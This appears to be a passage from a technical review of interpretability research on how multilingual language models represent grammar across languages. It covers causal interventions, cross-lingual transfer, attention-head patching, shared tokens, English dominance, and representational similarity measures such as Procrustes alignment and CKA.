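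*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measures the effect of a swap by comparing the odds of the two verbs before and after it. If "is" has a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of "is". If "is" has 0.2 and "are" 0.6 afterwards, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "are". The measure is the natural logarithm of the product of these odds, log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. It is zero when the swap doesn't change the odds.

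### How the search can mislead

A large effect from this search means little without a control, because the search trains a direction specifically to change the output. Arora and colleagues found that it could make the Pythia models produce even arbitrary pairings of input and output. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the search's directions had an average effect of 9.95 on English grammar tasks, compared with 3.42 for directions from ordinary probes. When they adjusted for success on arbitrary pairings, the directions from probes had the larger effect, 3.79 compared with 2.48.

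A swap can also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, a model's state might consist of two numbers, (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one. Later parts of the model don't use the first number. The second is always 0 in practice, but setting it to 1 would make the model produce a plural verb. A swap from plural to singular along a = (0.71, 0.71) turns (−1, 0) into roughly (0, 1), so the model produces a plural verb even though it normally uses neither number to choose its verbs.

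Makelov and colleagues argue that an intervention is less likely to act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use when researchers change the state passed between layers than when they change activations inside a feed-forward layer. Testing the direction in another language also helps guard against this problem, although both languages could share the unused pathway.

Even a direction that the model uses may not represent what its label suggests. Geiger and colleagues found a direction that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that it encoded the identities of the two words rather than their relation. Similarly, a direction that seems to encode grammatical number could instead encode the identities of particular nouns, so experiments need to test it on words that researchers did not use to train it.

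### Transfer between fifteen languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses distributed alignment search to learn a direction in a model's activations from one language, then tests it in others. The study covers three constructions and four models: mGPT (1.3 billion parameters, 61 training languages), tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion parameters, more than 70 languages), and the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, which Meta trained on general web text.

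| Construction | English example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | "The man near the cabinet is", "The men near the cabinet are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James lied because he", "Mary lied because she" | 13 |
| Object question | "I know that she saw the", "I know what she saw." | 7 |

The last construction is a filler-gap dependency, in which "what" fills a gap later in the sentence. Because "what" stands for the thing seen, the sentence can end after "saw". If "that" replaces "what", "saw" still needs an object. Not every construction was possible in all 15 languages. Chinese, for example, has no number agreement.

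The models were at least 90% accurate in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction in the state passed between layers for each language, each layer and each of three positions in the sentence. They tested each direction on 100 new sentence pairs in its own language and in all the others.

One of the two main controls paired the same sentences with unrelated words, so that "dog" had to follow "The man" and "run" had to follow "The men". A direction for number should not affect this choice. The other control applied a direction learned for one construction to a different one.

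In all four models, for all three constructions and at every position, directions had significantly more effect in other languages than in either control. The effects also moved through the models similarly across languages. In early layers the swap worked at the subject, in middle layers at the words in between, and in late layers just before the verb or pronoun. One would expect this pattern if the information travels from the subject towards the word that depends on it.

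Boguraev and colleagues also considered whether the directions merely encode translations, in which case an English direction for "is" and "are" would work in Italian only because Italian has equivalent words. They tested the agreement directions on verbs from outside the training pairs, such as "has" and "have", and transfer between languages remained well above the controls. The result was weaker for object questions, where transfer with new words was significantly above the random-word control in only 4 of the 12 combinations of model and position, and in none for mGPT. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of languages and to measuring transfer relative to the effects within each language, which were very large.

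These details affect how much we can learn from the experiment about grammar as opposed to meaning. A model could pass the pronoun test using only a feature for whether a person is male or female. The object question is the most purely grammatical of the three constructions, but it was tested in the fewest languages and has the weakest evidence from new words.

The choice of languages also limits the findings. Only three of the 15 languages, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, are from outside the Indo-European family, and they appear only in the pronoun test. The results for agreement and object questions therefore cover only Indo-European languages. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and leans towards widely spoken languages, and caution that sentences built from templates differ from natural text.

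### Typological distance and central languages

Transfer was stronger between some languages than others. To find out why, Boguraev and colleagues used a database that describes each language as a list of syntactic properties, such as whether the verb precedes its object. From these lists they calculated typological distance, a measure of how much two languages differ in their recorded properties. They then fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each model and each language.

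Greater distance was associated with weaker transfer at all three positions in all three constructions. For each additional standard deviation of distance, the effect was 0.43 to 0.58 lower for agreement, 0.32 to 0.50 lower for pronouns and 0.54 to 1.04 lower for object questions. Assuming natural logarithms, a drop of 0.5 means the swap multiplies the odds by a factor about 40% smaller.

Language family predicted transfer less well. Transfer was sometimes significantly better between related languages than between languages in general, but for object questions the difference was not significant. Boguraev and colleagues had expected smaller models to share more across languages, as the smaller XLM-R did in Stańczak and colleagues' study, but size made no significant difference overall. In the agreement and pronoun tests, distance mattered slightly more in the larger models at some positions.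 All four models are small by current standards, so this trend may not continue in much larger ones.

Typological distance is also hard to separate from other kinds of similarity. Languages with similar syntax tend to have more related words and shared tokens, and Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to estimate these influences separately. Shared tokens could therefore explain some of the transfer, but not all of it, because transfer also exceeded the controls between languages with different scripts.

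The researchers then asked which languages transfer most. They found what they call hubs, languages whose directions work well elsewhere and in which other languages' directions also work well. The hubs tended to be typologically central, meaning close on average to the other languages in the sample. The researchers had expected languages with plenty of training text to be the best sources of transfer and those with little to be the main recipients, but they did not find this split. They could check for it only in mGPT, because the training data of the other three models are not public.

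| Correlation with a language's overall transfer in mGPT | Agreement | Pronoun gender | Object question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Centrality has the higher correlation each time, but for pronouns the correlation with the amount of text is nearly as high. The correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call them suggestive. With 7 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant by the usual test, so the result for object questions is borderline.

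The hubs also follow partly from the effect of distance. If transfer weakens with distance, a language close to most of the others will almost automatically have high average transfer. Which languages are central depends on the sample. This one is mostly European, so a fairly typical European language is bound to be central. A sample of mainly Bantu or Austronesian languages would have other hubs.

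### Attention heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the attention heads that support agreement. They studied 29 languages in six models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The verb changes with its subject in 24 of these languages, including Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish, Hindi and Spanish. It does not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Swedish, for example, uses "talar" for "I speak", "she speaks" and "they speak". English is in between, since most verbs in the present tense change only after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun.

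Each prompt was a grammar exercise in the language under test that named a verb, asked for its present tense and ended with a pronoun. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, such as Spanish "meto" and "metes" ("I put" and "you put"), which share the token "met". They also left out prompts the model got wrong. They then patched one attention head at a time, copying its output from a run with one pronoun into a run with another.

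They measured the result in two ways, both based on the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Target-logit recovery is the increase in the score of the form that belongs to the first pronoun. Minimal-pair recovery considers the gap between the scores of the two competing forms:

recovery = (gap after patching − gap before patching) / (gap in the original run − gap before patching).

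Suppose the model scores "speaks" 4 points above "speak" after "she" and 2 points below it after "they". If patching a head's output from the "she" run into the "they" run raises the gap from −2 to 1, it recovers 3 of the 6 points, or one half. This measure requires two different verb forms, so it doesn't work for Swedish, which uses "talar" with both pronouns. Target-logit recovery does work, because changing the pronoun can still change the score of "talar".

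For each language and model, the recovery scores form a map of how much each head matters. Gidi and colleagues correlated these maps between languages within the same model, ignoring whether a head promoted or suppressed the form. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between languages that have agreement was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical maps. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pronouns and the direction of patching. Correlations varied widely between pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and some pairs that are not closely related also had high correlations. Target-logit recovery gave lower and more variable correlations, so the languages seem to share most in the step of choosing between verb forms.

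A correlation of 0.59 is difficult to judge without knowing how similar the maps would be for unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in BLOOM-560M, using sentences for the model to complete, like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to ...". The correlation between the heads active in English and in Chinese was 0.72. Between this task and an unrelated one, both in English, it was still 0.48, so some heads are evidently useful for almost any task. Zhang and colleagues measured how often heads were active, not the effect of patching them, so their baseline can't be directly compared with the 0.59, but it suggests that part of that correlation has nothing to do with agreement.

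Gidi and colleagues compared languages that have agreement with languages that don't. Under target-logit recovery, the maps of two languages with agreement were more similar than those of a language with agreement and one without. The maps of languages without agreement were not very similar to one another, even though Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related. In all six models, the English maps became more similar to those of the other languages with agreement when the verb had to change, as in "she speaks". The shifts were largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1.

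Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether two languages require the same grammatical operation than on which languages they are. English is good evidence for this because the requirement changes within a single language. But noise could explain part of the contrast. When every pronoun takes the same verb form, patching has little to restore, so a map of its effects may be mostly noise and correlate poorly with any other map. This could account for the low correlations in Swedish and in English phrases like "you speak", though not for the high ones where the verb changes.

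The heads also appear to function similarly. In languages with agreement, the most important heads directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without it. When two languages with agreement had an important head in common, it divided its attention in much the same way in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison has only three categories: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Even the average divisions for languages with and without agreement, which Gidi and colleagues treat as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

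Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that patching attention heads leaves out much of the mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a single head in Pythia-1B carries the subject's number in English, but feed-forward neurons in later layers promote or suppress the verb forms. Languages could share the head but use different neurons to select the verb form. The patching results may also not extend to ordinary sentences, since a prompt that asks for a verb form might activate what the model has learned from conjugation tables.

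### What graded sharing means

Boguraev and colleagues found that a direction learned in one language transfers to nearly all the others, but less well to more distant ones. This result falls between what we would expect if a model had one grammar for all languages, in which case a direction learned in English should work about equally well in Dutch and Farsi, and if it had a separate grammar for each, in which case the direction should work in neither. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found the same gradient by identifying the units in a model that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Across 57 languages, languages with more similar syntax shared more of their units for subject-verb agreement.

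Their English experiments show that these units affect a model's judgements, though more in some models than in others. Switching off the most responsive 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven models, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

More than one arrangement inside a model could produce graded transfer. Each language might have its own direction for number, tilted slightly away from the others. If the cosine between the English and Italian directions is 0.8, a swap along the English one makes 0.8², or 64%, of the intended change along the Italian one. If the cosine is 0.5, it makes 25%. Alternatively, all languages might use exactly the same direction, while some also rely on additional signals that the swap doesn't change. The circuits in Gemma 2B and Qwen fit this second arrangement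 better, but Boguraev and colleagues' figures are compatible with either. If the directions are tilted, the languages have similar features for number but don't, strictly speaking, share one.

Overlap between parts may also understate how much languages share. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an algorithm to extract circuits from Pythia models for the same task with common words and with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, yet a circuit extracted for one group of words generally worked for the others too. This was true of copying a sequence and, in a smaller test, of subject-verb agreement. Circuits extracted for English and Hungarian could likewise appear separate when they aren't.

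A head can also apparently do the same job in several languages without representing them alike. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports on heads that help to set the word order of a translation. French puts "green" after "car" ("voiture verte"), while Dutch puts it before. When the researchers took the state at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B during a translation into Dutch and copied it into a translation into French, the model tended to begin with the adjective, but still in French. They traced this largely to one head. Replacing that head's output with its average output for another language shifted the word order only if the two languages order their words differently. The effects were small, and in Aya Expanse 8B they were less regular. But the head's average activity was no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different ones.

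Transfer also cannot show everything that a mechanism does in the second language. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which was not in their sample. Besides a singular and a plural, Arabic has a dual for exactly two things. A direction learned from English singulars and plurals might work less well in Arabic because of the dual. Distributed alignment search could detect the weaker transfer, but it would not show that the dual was the reason or how the model represents the dual. Researchers would have to work out the Arabic mechanism itself to learn that.

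These findings suggest an experiment on how people process several languages, though they don't establish the answer. Bilingual speakers who have just heard a construction in one language are often more likely to use the equivalent construction in their other language, an effect called priming. Boguraev and colleagues propose testing whether priming is stronger between languages that show more transfer in models.

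## Could the sharing come from how multilingual models are trained?

A multilingual model uses the same vocabulary of tokens and the same parameters for all its languages, and its training text is often mostly English, with many translations and some stray foreign sentences mixed in. Any of these could lead the model to treat two languages alike, so shared features might reflect how the model was engineered more than how languages work.

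Researchers usually test these explanations by measuring transfer, which is how well a model does a task in one language after learning it in another. In XNLI, a common task, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Transfer on XNLI requires similar representations of meaning, but it is only indirect evidence about grammar.

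### Shared word pieces

Many tokens, or word pieces, such as numerals, names and parts of web addresses, occur in several languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, suggested that these common pieces lead a model to represent different languages in similar ways. A model starts from the same list of numbers for "1945" in English and in German text, so it may come to represent the English and German words near it similarly, and the effect could then spread to other words. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) reports a strong correlation in mBERT between the percentage of overlapping pieces and transfer. But related languages also tend to have more pieces in common, so the correlation has other possible explanations.

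Pires and colleagues also found transfer that direct overlap can't explain. After they taught mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, it correctly labelled 91% of words in Hindi, which uses Devanagari. Urdu and Hindi have very similar grammar. When they trained mBERT on English and tested it on Japanese, which puts its verbs last, accuracy was only 49%.

A cleaner test removes the overlap and leaves everything else unchanged. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character in English text by a large constant. Fake-English keeps English grammar and word frequencies but shares no characters with any other language. They trained small bilingual versions of BERT on English or Fake-English plus one other language. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues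 (2025) ran a similar test on models that continue a text, as modern chatbots do. They gave each language its own copy of every token and compared this with the usual shared vocabulary. The table shows XNLI accuracy in the second language after training on the task in English (or Fake-English).

| Second language | BERT, shared pieces | BERT, no shared pieces | Text-continuing model, shared pieces | Text-continuing model, no shared pieces |
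|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | not tested | not tested |
| German | not tested | not tested | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | not tested | not tested | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | not tested | not tested | 61.3% | 32.9% |

The two experiments seem to contradict each other. Removing the overlap made almost no difference to BERT, but it nearly eliminated transfer in the other models. One possible reason is that BERT's training mixes the languages in another way. The training selects 15% of the tokens for the model to predict and replaces a tenth of those with random tokens from the whole vocabulary, so about 1.5% of the tokens in an English sentence are random and may come from the other language. Kallini and colleagues also acknowledge that longer training or a different model size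 might change their result. It is still unclear when transfer depends on the overlap.

Kallini and colleagues also found that pieces with similar meanings in both languages help most. When English and Arabic shared only the half of their common pieces closest in meaning, accuracy in Arabic was 61.1%, about the same as when they shared all of them. When they shared only the other half, it was 49.4%. In the more distant language pairs, sharing only the dissimilar half also led the models to represent pieces with different meanings similarly, so shared pieces can create a false resemblance between languages.

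Different scripts are a weaker safeguard against this than they seem. Of the tokens in the Chinese training text, 71% were of types that also occurred at least once in the English training text. These types include punctuation and numerals, and probably many Chinese characters that appeared in the English text. A feature that responds to both "keys" and its Arabic translation isn't simply responding to a shared token, but shared tokens elsewhere in the text may have helped to align the two languages during training. Even if that is how the feature came to be shared, it could still represent grammatical number.

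Word frequencies alone are not enough to align the languages. When K and colleagues replaced the second language's text with random words that matched its original word frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%. When they kept the sentences but heavily scrambled the word order in both languages, accuracy was 62.5% for Spanish and 43.1% for Hindi, compared with 70.9% and 59.6% for unscrambled text. The model could evidently use information about which words occur together, even without reliable word order. Words for bread and eating occur together in most languages, so some of the transfer probably comes from people writing about the same world.

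### Limited capacity and shared parameters

A small model might share features because it has no room for separate ones. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested this with a tiny BERT trained on the New Testament in English and a Fake-English copy. They scored the model from 0 to 1 by averaging how often its representations matched a sentence or word with its translation. They then made the model much larger, or removed parts that the languages shared.

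| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Separate codes for word position in each language | 0.30 |
| Separate position codes and special markers, and no random replacement of words | 0.12 |
| The same three changes in the much larger model | 0.00 |
| Fake-English sentences in reverse order | 0.01 |
| A different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |

The small model with the three changes predicted its training text about as well as the original, so a model can learn two languages without aligning them. Capacity matters, but much less than the shared parts. Making the model larger while keeping those parts lowered the score only from 0.70 to 0.58.

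Other experiments give capacity pressure little support. If it caused the sharing, larger models should transfer less, but K and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between Fake-English and Russian narrowed from 18.9 to 13.3 points as a 12-layer BERT grew from 4 million to 133 million parameters, and was 14.2 points at 283 million. The larger XLM-R in Stańczak and colleagues' study did share fewer neurons between languages, but Boguraev and colleagues found no significant effect of size on the transfer of grammatical directions. Depth may matter more than size. When K and colleagues kept the number of parameters roughly constant, the gap was 21.6 points with one layer and 11.3 with 24.

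The reversed language is the best evidence that capacity pressure isn't enough by itself. The model was just as small, and the two languages had the same words and phrases, though one was in reverse order, but the model did not align them. Dufter and Schütze suspect that BERT's position codes are responsible. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position depends on the sentence's length. Reversal had a smaller effect on real text. In a model trained on English, German and Hindi, reversing the German text reduced German XNLI accuracy from 57% to 41%, which is still above chance.

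### Is English the common language inside the model?

A model that learns mostly from English might convert other languages into something like English and process that. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used a method called the logit lens to look for this in Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. After its last layer, a model multiplies its state h by a matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state after an earlier layer, to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

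One of their prompts asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the lens typically shows no clear prediction for such prompts in the first 40 layers. The English word, here "flower", is the most likely from layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word overtakes it only in the last ten. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts rather than a translation into English, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model has seen so much English. Their evidence is that most of the state in these layers points in directions that have little effect on the lens's scores, so it contains a lot that isn't an English word.

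Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger English bias. They had four newer open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, this happened with 71% of words in Gemma-2-27b, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. They also tried to steer each model towards a topic by adding a direction, derived from sentences in a particular language, to its internal activity. Directions from English generally worked better than directions from the language the model was writing in. If the models represented topics neutrally, we would expect directions from all the languages to work about equally well.

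This bias seems to affect meaning more than grammar. In Aya and Llama, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, for example, the logit lens showed "water" before "eau" but no English equivalent of "du" or "le". But the evidence about grammar is limited because the logit lens can only show words. A feature for plural number could be based on English without corresponding to any English word.

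English does influence how at least one multilingual model handles the grammar of other languages. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022), in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, studied two constructions that are optional in Spanish or Greek. Spanish speakers can say "yo volveré" ("I will return") or just "volveré", and Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb. English normally requires the pronoun and puts the subject first. The researchers compared multilingual BERT (mBERT) with models trained only on Spanish or only on Greek. Using sentences from annotated collections, they measured how strongly each model predicted a key word in the English-like sentences and in the others. mBERT favoured the English-like constructions significantly more than the single-language models did.

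Papadimitriou and colleagues could not determine whether this accent came from the dominance of English or from the quality of the other languages' text. mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, much of which is translated, and a Spanish article translated from English may have more pronouns than one originally written in Spanish.

The most direct test of whether sharing depends on English is to train a model without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English text from 90% to 20%. They trained another model on equal parts of the other four languages. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reconstruct the outputs of the feed-forward neurons in the same layer and all later ones, so researchers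 can follow a feature's influence through the model.

For each feature, they calculated the proportion p of its active text samples that came from each language, and from these a score:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ... + p₅ log p₅) / log 5.

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that is active in a single language scores 0. A feature that is active equally often in two languages and inactive in the rest scores log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. The average score was low in early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

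Shared features therefore don't need English, or any dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", which is harder to establish with only one model trained without English. The pattern was also absent from their 4-layer models. The score measures only how widely a feature is active across languages, so a feature for commas would score highly. When they traced circuits for individual predictions, those for determiners (words such as "the" and "a") remained largely specific to each language. This fits Schut and colleagues' finding about small grammatical words. It doesn't contradict the evidence for a shared feature for grammatical number, since a model with such a feature would still need separate circuits to choose "les" in French and "die" in German.

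### How to recognise an English category

Harrasse and colleagues' result leaves open whether a particular feature in an English-dominated model is really an English feature. Such a model might learn grammatical number mainly from English, then connect French nouns to the feature it already has. The feature would pass the usual tests for a shared feature, because it would respond to plural nouns in both languages and affect their verbs, but it would still distinguish singular from plural the way English does.

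A better test of this would use words whose grammatical number differs between the languages. Ordinary examples like "keys" and "clés" can't settle the question, because both words are plural and both refer to several things. "Trousers", however, is plural in English even for one garment, while the French "pantalon" is singular. If the feature is English, it should mark "pantalon" as plural. If it follows French grammar, or represents the idea of more than one thing, it should mark "pantalon" as singular. "Furniture" is singular in English and "meubles" is plural in French, so an English feature should wrongly mark "meubles" as singular.

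Changing the dominant language would be another good test. If one model's training text were 90% French and another's were 90% English, an imported category should have different boundaries in each model. Harrasse and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could already compare the one trained on 90% English text with the one trained on no English.

There is already some reason to doubt that all shared grammar is English. In *Deep Subjecthood*, classifiers trained on Basque leaned towards the ergative pattern, which English doesn't have. In mGPT, how well a language transferred was more clearly linked to how typologically central it was than to how much text it had. A model that reliably writes "le pantalon est" must also represent the noun's French number somewhere, whatever its English feature indicates. English influence should therefore be easiest to find where the other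 language allows a choice, as with Spanish pronouns and Greek word order.

### Stray foreign text and translations

Training text described as monolingual usually contains some text in other languages. Schut and colleagues list Gemma-2-27b as trained on English alone, yet they had it write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. It presumably learned these languages from foreign text in its training data. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) makes this argument about English models in general. Even a very small share of a large collection can be a lot of text. The 0.17% of Llama-2's training text that was in German, for example, came to 3.4 billion tokens.

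Stray text could produce sharing by teaching a supposedly English model another language, or by putting two languages side by side, as when an Indonesian sentence contains English words. Translations could also produce sharing because they give the model the same content in both languages. Dufter and Schütze's score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when each language got a different half of the New Testament, so that the model never saw both a sentence and its translation. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because each language also had half as much text and the model predicted text less well.

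Sentences that mix languages are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the influence between languages. For *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) discarded any training sentence in which more than 5% of the words appeared to belong to a language other than the main one, which removed about 48 million sentences for Indonesian alone. Their models still showed effects of one language on another that depended on how similar the languages' syntax was. However, the filter would not have removed translations if the translated text was in one language throughout.

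### How shared features develop during training

The explanations also differ on when sharing should appear. If it comes from a shared vocabulary, languages with the same script should overlap early. If it arises because shared features use parameters more efficiently, a model might first learn separate features for each language and merge them later. In Dufter and Schütze's small models, alignment between the two languages increased late in training, when predictions were no longer improving much.

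Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed the 1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers published copies from different stages of training. They compared copies that had trained on 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. Separate autoencoders would have found different features for each copy, so they used a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for all three. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three copies' activity on the same text, the feature strengths are

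f = max(0, W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b).

The crosscoder then reconstructs each copy's activity from f with a separate set of directions. The researchers estimated how much each feature helped each copy choose the correct verb form, and inspected the ten most important features at each stage.

Many of the early features were specific to one language, such as one that detected the main verb only in English. The early features that worked across languages mostly detected punctuation. Later in training, more of the important features responded to several languages, including one that detected the first word of expressions such as "accustomed to" in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that language-specific features merge into shared ones.

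The crosscoder makes this merging hard to observe directly. It gives each feature a single strength calculated from all three copies, so it can't show a feature responding only to English in the first copy and to both English and French in the last. Some of the examples also fit the account poorly. The feature for "accustomed to" mattered about equally in all three copies, as did one for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

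Their counts of overlapping features are stronger evidence. For number agreement, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared a moderate number of their ten most important features at 6 billion tokens, slightly fewer at 55 billion and considerably more at 341 billion. BLOOM was about as accurate at 55 billion tokens as at the end of training, so the additional sharing wasn't needed to get the verbs right. A shared vocabulary could explain the early overlap between languages in the Latin script, but the late increase fits better with a gradual move towards more compact representations.

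Hindi and Arabic shared little with the other languages even at the end of training, and most of what Hindi did share was punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues note that Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, depending on the verb's aspect, and the important features for Hindi contained more information about both. Hindi may therefore need a different mechanism. But it also has a different script and may have had too little training text, and the study can't separate these explanations.

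### Models with a first and a second language

In a model like BLOOM, dozens of languages influence one another at once. Issam and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 models on two languages each. The second language was always English, and the first was one of 15 others, including German, Finnish, Arabic, Thai and Japanese. Training took 64,000 steps. They introduced English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, and the model saw both languages from then on. For each bilingual model, they also trained a counterpart on English alone with the same vocabulary.

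The researchers tested the models' English grammar on 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, by checking whether each model assigned a higher probability to the acceptable one. To keep gains and losses from cancelling out, they separately counted the pairs that the bilingual model got right and the English-only model got wrong (positive transfer), and the reverse (negative transfer).

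When training on both languages began together, negative transfer did not have a statistically significant correlation with the first language's syntactic distance from English (the rank correlation was 0.37 in absolute value). When English began after 48,000 steps, the correlation was 0.74, with more distant languages causing more errors. A later start also means less training on English, which could by itself explain why a bilingual model makes more errors than its English-only counterpart. But it can't explain why Japanese causes more errors than German, since English began at the same step in both models.

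Issam and colleagues also placed a translation of the acceptable sentence before each pair, to test for the priming effect known from bilingual speakers. In the later layers, German, French and Spanish translations increasingly helped the model's performance, while Japanese, Korean and Thai ones increasingly hurt it. The translations were all meant to have the same meaning, so meaning alone shouldn't produce this difference, though German and French also share more vocabulary with English. The method follows Arnett and colleagues (2025), who used priming in bilingual models as evidence of abstract grammatical structure, but only with constructions that are grammatical in both languages.

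The first language also affected which parts of the model handled English. In each model, the researchers selected the 5% of units in each component that responded most strongly to acceptable English sentences compared with unacceptable ones, then compared these units between models with different first languages. When English began later, models whose first languages had similar syntax shared more of these units, with rank correlations between syntactic distance and overlap of about −0.23 to −0.26. There was no significant correlation when both languages began together or when models were trained on English alone. The effect is weak, and the 105 comparisons are not independent because they involve only 15 languages.

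Here English was the language being influenced. Issam and colleagues found influence in both directions, but much less when they tested the dominant language. English probably influences other languages in most multilingual models because so much of the training text is in English. A model trained mainly on Japanese would probably show Japanese influence in its English.

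## Do models trained separately on one language each become alike, and in grammar or only in meaning?

Shared word pieces, limited capacity and the dominance of English can make representations of two languages alike only if one model learns both. A stronger control is to train one model on English alone and another on German alone, then compare them. These models share no parameters, vocabulary or training text. If they still organise translations of the same sentences similarly, which researchers call representational convergence, the similarity must come from the languages themselves, from what people write about, or from how such networks learn.

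Training the models separately also makes them harder to compare. In a multilingual model, a researcher can take the direction that represents plural in English and test it in Spanish. Separate models start from different random parameters, so the tenth number in one model's state doesn't correspond to the tenth number in the other's. Strictly speaking, two such models can't share a feature and can only arrange sentences in the same way relative to one another.

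### Comparing models without common coordinates

Suppose each model's state consists of only two numbers. The English model represents three sentences as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the German model represents their translations as (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). No sentence has the same numbers as its translation, but a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x), moves every English point exactly onto its German counterpart.

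The Procrustes rotation is the turn that does this best. If X lists the English states, one row per sentence, and Y lists the German ones, it is the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I.

The condition allows rotation and reflection but no stretching, so lengths and angles stay the same. In the example, W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With real models the fit is never exact, so researchers test it on sentences they did not use to find W. A fourth English sentence at (1, 2) should land at (−2, 1), and the nearest German sentence should be its translation. W also converts directions. If (1, 0) stands for plural number in the English model, (0, 1) should stand for it in the German one.

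Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two arrangements are without finding the rotation. The researcher first shifts each model's states so that they average zero, then calculates the dot product of every two sentences within each model. This gives two tables, Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ for English and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ for German. The score is the cosine similarity of the tables:

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²).

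Rotating all the points together doesn't change any dot product, so the example scores 40/40, or 1. If the researcher moves the first German sentence to the end of the list, so that every sentence has the wrong partner, the score is still 28/40, or 0.7. With only three sentences, even a wrong matching gets a high score. A CKA score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for shuffled translations.

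### Nine models with one language each

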